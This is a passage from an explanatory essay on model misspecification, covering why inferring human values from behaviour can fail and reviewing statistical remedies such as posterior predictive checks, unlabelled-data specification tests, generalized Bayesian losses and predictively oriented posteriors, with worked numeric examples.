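Steinhardt proposes a stricter standard: an inferred quantity is good if it leads to good predictions in a wide range of counterfactual settings, not only the one the data came from. For the drinks model, these settings would include a heatwave and a winter discount. For the slippery floor, they would include the same person on a dry floor, whose first step would distinguish between the two rewards. An inferred utility function would then have to be correct in every aspect that could affect an action in one of these settings.

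Steinhardt admits that it is less clear how to train a model this way, since the counterfactual outcomes are usually missing from the data. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more modest approach and examines which actions an agent might take after a shift, given every model of the world that fits its past behaviour. For the slippery floor, a similar analysis of the possible rewards would rule out neither left nor right.

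Even perfect counterfactual prediction may not be enough to infer human values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking in many different circumstances, even if an effective treatment were available. A model in which he values smoking would predict this correctly, yet he may be addicted and not value it at all.

### Objection: the problem is too little data

One commenter on Steinhardt's essay argues that the real problem is limited data, because a well-specified model can fail in the same way. Their example is a very flexible model that classifies ordinary inputs well but fails on deliberately altered ones. The commenter adds that if plentiful data still don't reveal the hidden quantity, the model must be misspecified.

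The first claim is right, and the dead pixels described earlier are another example. The second is wrong, because a correct model with unlimited data still fails on the slippery floor. More varied data would solve that problem, but only part of the problem with the drinks. If the shop offered its discounts at random, the model would learn that they don't affect the choice between iced and hot tea. It would still infer that customers are indifferent, and no amount of purchase data would correct this unless it included the weather.

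### Objection: a capable learner would widen its model

Another commenter argues that learning human values is itself a research project, so it requires an AI system capable of scientific work. If such a system were fitting a line to data that obviously followed a parabola, it would try other kinds of curve until it found one that appeared well-specified.

This works when the misfit is visible. Alice's nine days are hard to explain as noisy optimal choice, and a learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting does better. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes robots that flag human input that none of their hypotheses explains well. Its own method uses a similar diagnosis to choose which questions to ask the person. But the drinks model with discounts has no misfit, so a learner would need some other reason to suspect that the weather matters.

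Widening the model creates another difficulty. Someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative, so a learner that allows for every kind of irrationality cannot tell from behaviour alone which description is true. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this in general. A scientific AI system could gather more evidence than a fixed record of behaviour by running experiments and questioning people, but it would still have to assume something about how their answers and actions relate to what they value.

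*Supervised Reward Inference* learns part of the link between behaviour and rewards from data. It collects behaviour on tasks with known rewards and trains a model to infer rewards directly from that behaviour. The model must then work on tasks with unknown rewards, where people may behave differently.

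## Methods for detecting a wrong model and learning with one

A method can handle a wrong model well on data like the training data without helping on data unlike it. Tempered posteriors and SafeBayes, for example, change how fast a learner settles on the closest parameter for the training inputs, but usually not which parameter that is. Importance weighting and disagreement-based regression target new kinds of inputs, but importance weighting needs a sample of those inputs and disagreement-based regression has no practical algorithm yet. The methods below can also be judged by whether they help on data unlike the training data.

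### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The modeller draws a parameter setting from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size with it, and repeats this many times. They then compute a summary, such as the largest value, for the real dataset and each simulated one. If the real dataset's summary lies far out in the tail of the simulated summaries, the model or the prior is probably wrong.

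One way to check the straight line fitted to y = x², with 100 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, is to subtract the average y in the middle half of the range from the average y in the two outer quarters. For any straight line, this difference is zero apart from noise, and in the simulated datasets it has a standard deviation of about 0.025. In the real data it is about 0.125, so the check easily detects the curvature.

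A check that uses a badly chosen summary won't reveal that the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian fitted to two groups around −3 and 3, comparing averages misses the problem, because the posterior is centred on the real data's average and the simulated datasets therefore share it. Comparing variances reveals the problem, since the simulated variance is about 1 and the real variance is about 10. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that checks are known to raise too few alarms when they use the same data for fitting and testing. Statisticians correct for this by calibrating the check on simulated data, removing the summary's information from the posterior, or checking against held-out data.

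None of these corrections helps if the model fails only outside the training distribution. In the earlier example of a relation that bends at x = 3, the line is exactly right at every training input, so every summary of the training data or of held-out data from the same source looks normal. Detecting the error would require outputs measured beyond x = 3.

### Specification tests with unlabelled inputs

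New inputs can be easy to obtain even when their outputs are slow or expensive to get. A hospital has scans of its current patients long before it knows who will develop cancer. Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, use inputs without known outputs to test linear regressions. They point out that most specification tests only require the model's errors to average zero at each input under the training distribution, while their own test requires this under any distribution of inputs.

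The test fits the model twice, once by ordinary least squares and once with importance weights that make the training inputs resemble the new ones. If the model contains the true regression function, both fits approach the same coefficients, so a large gap between them is evidence against the model. When the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the new ones have density 2x, the slopes of the two lines fitted to y = x² approach 1 and 1.2, as computed earlier. With 100 measurements, that gap is about six standard errors.

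Kato and Kawarazaki's formula would count it as only three, because it treats the errors in the two fits as independent even though both fits use the same outputs. This probably explains some weak results in their simulations. For a correct model with seven coefficients, the test statistic should average about seven, but it stayed below 1.4 at all 13 sample sizes they tried. When a model wrongly left out an interaction between inputs, the test rejected it in only 2 of 65 cases. In a second simulation, the test rejected none of five wrong models with 1,000 or fewer data points, but all five with 3,000.

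They also tried the test on two real datasets, split so that the training and test inputs differed. With 376 Californian schools, it rejected no model. With 5,766 records from an experiment on class sizes in Tennessee, it rejected one model at every split, and that model's test error was about 50 times that of the others. So the test can give warning of a failure under shift before anyone has seen a new output, at least when the sample is large and the failure is severe.

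Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because a wrong model can also pass. Suppose y = x², the training inputs lie evenly between −1 and 1, and the new inputs cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1, with two thirds of them around 0. The best line is y = 1/3 for both distributions, so the test finds no gap, but the line's average squared error is 2.5 times as large on the new inputs. The test also needs the two distributions to cover the same range, because the weights are otherwise zero or infinite. It therefore cannot detect the bend at x = 3.

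One could avoid using new inputs by trying many sets of weights until two fits disagree. Kato and Kawarazaki warn that this search would eventually reject a correct model by chance.

### Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss

Many methods for learning with a wrong model start from another way of writing Bayes' rule. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the posterior is the one that minimises

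E_q[−log p(D | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is smaller when q favours parameters that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Substituting Bayes' rule turns the sum into KL(q ‖ posterior) − log p(D). Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q is the posterior, the posterior minimises the sum.

This variational form never assumes that p(D | θ) describes the real process. Jewson therefore regards the posterior as valid under a wrong model for anyone who accepts the two terms as a sensible measure of how good a set of beliefs is. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, goes further and replaces −log p(D | θ) with any loss ℓ(D, θ) that measures how badly a parameter suits the data. The solution is then proportional to

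p(θ) exp(−ℓ(D, θ)).

The main gain is robustness to outliers. Log loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so one extreme value can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose 99 measurements from a standard Gaussian average exactly zero, and a faulty instrument adds a reading of 100. With a Gaussian likelihood and a flat prior, the posterior is centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, limits the influence of the faulty reading. If the loss becomes linear at an error of 2, the estimate moves by only about 0.02.

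Jewson cites work that used another loss, the classification error itself, in logistic regression, which improved predictions when the model was wrong. This approach loses some efficiency when the model is right, and the scale of the loss is arbitrary. Doubling the loss leaves the best parameter unchanged but roughly halves the posterior variance, so the user has to calibrate the scale, usually with a learning rate like the one in a tempered posterior.

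Changing the loss does not stop the fit from depending on the training inputs. Without noise, the line with the smallest average absolute error for y = x² between 0 and 1 is y = x − 3/16. At x = 3, this line predicts 2.81 and the least-squares line predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9.

A robust loss can even increase the error after a shift, because rare examples of the new kind look like outliers. In an earlier example, 99% of the training inputs lay between 0 and 1 and 1% between 2 and 3, and least squares had an average squared error of 7.8 on the second range. Minimising the absolute error instead gives roughly y = 1.04x − 0.21, and the average squared error there rises to 16.8, because the only examples with information about that range have little influence on the fit.

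### Why the best prediction may need a mixture

Whichever loss is used, these posteriors usually narrow around one best parameter. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) argues that this is a poor strategy for prediction when the model is wrong. The argument compares two quantities from the earlier discussion of SafeBayes. The first is the average log loss of individual parameter settings, E_q[−log p(y | θ)], which appears in the variational form of Bayes' rule. The second is the log loss of the averaged prediction, −log E_q[p(y | θ)], which is the loss a forecaster incurs. The second is never larger than the first.

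With plenty of data, the prior hardly matters, and the ordinary posterior minimises the weighted average of the parameters' individual losses. Putting all the weight on the parameter with the lowest loss achieves this. If the model is correct, doing so also minimises the loss of the prediction averaged over parameters. If the model is wrong, a mixture of parameters may predict better than any single one, but the posterior still concentrates on the single best parameter as data accumulate.

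The single Gaussian fitted to two groups shows how large the difference can be. These are the average losses in nats:

| Distribution over the mean θ | Average loss of individual settings | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Half on −3 and half on 3 | 10.4 | 2.1 |

The mixture reproduces the real process exactly, but the posterior still converges to zero because each half of the mixture fits the other half's data very poorly.

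SafeBayes penalises such mixing, whereas Masegosa looks for a bound on the mixture's loss that is lower when the settings disagree. The bound is the average individual loss minus a diversity term, which is the variance of the probabilities that different settings give to the observed outcome, divided by twice the square of the largest such probability. In the earlier example of two settings that give the outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss was 1.20 and the mixture's loss was 0.69. The bound gives 1.11 and a tighter version gives 0.99, so even the tighter version captures less than half of the reduction in loss from mixing.

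This also suggests why ensembles benefit from diversity. Without the diversity term, an ensemble of five identical copies of the MAP estimate can be an optimal solution, even though it predicts no better than one copy. Masegosa tested the term on small networks, using images of clothing and CIFAR-10. All members of an ensemble started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, so only the diversity term could make them differ. The resulting ensembles had a lower log loss than a single network. A variational version also helped in most cases, but not for classifying CIFAR-10 images.

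The theory assumes that test data come from the training distribution, and the test images did come from it. Diversity among the networks can improve the average prediction on such images even if none of the networks is right about images from outside that distribution.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, optimise the averaged prediction directly. Their posterior, in its simplest form, is the distribution q that minimises

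Σ −log E_q[p(yᵢ | θ)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The only change from Bayes' rule is that the average comes before the logarithm. They prove that, under certain conditions, if the model is correct, this makes little difference in large samples, because the new posterior also narrows around the true parameter. If some mixture of the model's members predicts better than any one member, the new posterior eventually predicts better than the ordinary one. If a mixture matches the real process exactly, a condition they call convex recovery, the new posterior's predictions converge to the truth.

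In the two-group example, the new posterior settles on −3 and 3 with equal weight. After 10,000 observations, its standard deviation for θ is about 3, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary posterior. That spread describes how much of the data each value explains, whereas in Bayesian inference it would express doubt about a single true value.

The mixture also copes with a shift in how common the two groups are, because it has learned both groups and is wrong only about their proportions. If all new data come from the group around 3, it still gives half its probability to the other group, so its log loss is 0.69 nats per observation higher than the best model's. The log loss of the ordinary posterior's prediction, which is centred on zero, is 4.5 nats higher than the best model's.

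A curve is harder, because an average of straight lines is another straight line. Suppose the noise in the example y = x² has a known standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner may choose any Gaussian distribution over lines. With unlimited data between x = 0 and x = 1, the distribution with the best log loss for individual measurements has a slope standard deviation of about 0.24. At x = 3, the prediction is still about 2.8, but its standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 0.1. The prediction is then about 10 standard deviations from the true value of 9 instead of 62, so it is less overconfident but still badly wrong.

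McLatchie and colleagues illustrate their method with several datasets, including a simulated classification problem in which each input is a point in a square. The label is fixed in two opposite quarters of the square and decided by a fair coin in the other two. Ordinary logistic regression fits one diagonal boundary and is overconfident in the random quarters. The new posterior keeps both a horizontal and a vertical boundary, which give the same label in the predictable quarters and different labels in the random ones.

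They used logistic regression to predict success from distance for 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers. The data can't confirm this. If each putt is a separate yes-or-no outcome, a mixture of two logistic curves makes the same predictions as a single group whose success follows a curve of another shape. The drink purchases in the previous section had the same ambiguity.

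On house prices in 506 districts of Boston, the new posterior again had two peaks and predicted left-out districts better. This is partly an artefact, because the dataset caps values at $50,000, which creates a second cluster there. The largest test predicted redshift, which is related to distance, from the brightness of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars in several colours. The ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow, especially at nominal levels above 90%. The new posterior had much better coverage and a lower cross-validated log loss.

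None of these experiments changes the distribution of inputs between training and testing. They support the method as a way to predict more data of the same kind.

Computation is a serious limitation. McLatchie and colleagues approximate the posterior with a set of interacting parameter settings and say that simple versions are infeasible for high-dimensional problems. White, Bandy and Portone (2025), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a line to a curve and compared how many parameter settings were needed to estimate the two objectives. With 100 random settings, estimates of the ordinary loss were off by at most about 20%, while estimates of the predictive loss could be off by 600%. Estimating the predictive loss accurately took about 10,000 settings, which is impractical if each one requires a computationally demanding physical simulation.

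### Comparing the two posteriors

Since the ordinary and predictively oriented posteriors agree in large samples when the model is correct, a difference that persists in large samples is a sign that the model is wrong. Liu and colleagues test for this by computing both posteriors and measuring the average squared MMD between their predictions at the training inputs. To estimate how large a difference chance would produce if the model were correct, they simulate new datasets from the fitted model and repeat the calculation on each.

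In simulated regressions, the test detected wrong regression functions. It became more powerful with more data and less powerful with more parameters. The full test's repeated simulations take too much computation for some applications, including seismic tomography, which reconstructs the ground's structure from the travel times of waves. For tomography, Liu and colleagues only compared the two posteriors by eye. They simulated 256 travel times between 16 sensors and estimated the wave speed in 441 cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical with the correct sensor positions but clearly differed with wrong ones, where the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors.

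With this comparison, the modeller doesn't need to invent a rival model or a summary to check. But it reveals only errors that a mixture can reduce. If a model assumes a noise standard deviation of 3 and the real value is 1, mixing predictions from different parameter values makes them even wider, so both posteriors settle on the same parameter. The test also cannot detect the bend at x = 3, because it compares predictions at the training inputs.

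### A prior that depends on the new input

*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* lets the prior change with the input that needs a prediction, whereas the other methods rely on an ordinary prior to determine a model's uncertainty far from the data. For a yes-or-no classifier, the weight that the new prior gives each parameter setting includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the setting assigns to "yes" at the new input. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so it gives the uncertain setting about 25 times as much weight as the confident one.

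A single factor of this kind cannot override many training examples, but it can affect combinations of parameters that the examples do not determine. If one feature was constant in training, the data cannot separate its coefficient from the intercept. The prediction for a new input with a different value of that feature depends on how the effect is split between the two, and the prior then favours parameter settings that give uncertain predictions for that input.

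The prior also includes the same factor for every training input, which acts as if each training example came with two extra labels, one "yes" and one "no". If the real label at some input is always "yes", the exact posterior of a flexible classifier would settle on a probability of two thirds for "yes", however much data it had. The approximations that the method uses may change this. The extra labels don't change which label is more likely, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

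The experiments on this method involve shifts, unlike those on predictively oriented posteriors. In one simulation, the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, the test inputs lay between 0 and 1, and the noise grew with the input. Of the four methods compared, the new one had the lowest error and was the only one to capture the growing noise. In another simulation, the training data had a gap in the middle of the range, and the method was correctly less certain there. It also had the lowest calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies.

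Some of the tests on real images used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. In training, 90% of the images were clean, and at test time 90% were blurred or altered in contrast. Other tests used 500 photographs of celebrities, with an attribute such as grey hair that was common in training and rare in testing. The method had the highest accuracy in all six image experiments and the lowest or nearly the lowest error on three regression datasets.

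The experiments compared the method only with three others that tie uncertainty to the location or density of the training data, so they don't show whether it beats importance weighting. In the real datasets, about 10% of the training examples resembled the majority of the test examples, so the results concern rare inputs more than unseen ones. The experiments measured accuracy or prediction error instead of the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

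### Enlarging the model class

The most direct remedy for a wrong model is to use a model class that contains the truth or comes closer to it. Of the approaches in this section, only this one can correct the average prediction at x = 3 when all the data come from y = x² with x between 0 and 1.

Unnecessary flexibility makes extrapolation less precise, though. With 100 measurements, the standard error at x = 3 was 0.83 for parabolas, but adding cubic curves to the class raises it to 8.1. Getting it back to 0.83 takes about 95 times as much data. Between 0 and 1, adding cubics barely raises the standard error, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly detect the change. Jewson adds that a richer model can lose the structure and interpretability that made the simple one useful, and that even very complex models may be wrong.

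Modelers who understand the process can add less to the model. White and colleagues simulated a pollutant spreading through groundwater and fitted a model that left out dispersion, the extra spreading caused by uneven ground. The ordinary posterior concentrated on wrong values for the water's speed and the diffusion rate. They then added a dispersion term with two unknown parameters, which has roughly the right physical form but cannot match the simulated process exactly.

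The enlarged model described the measurements better, but its ordinary posterior was still too confident, so White and colleagues combined the new term with predictively oriented inference. They place such corrections inside the governing equations because a correction fitted only to the outputs has no clear meaning under new conditions. This is a good reason to expect better extrapolation, but they evaluated the predictions on the same measurements they used to fit the model.
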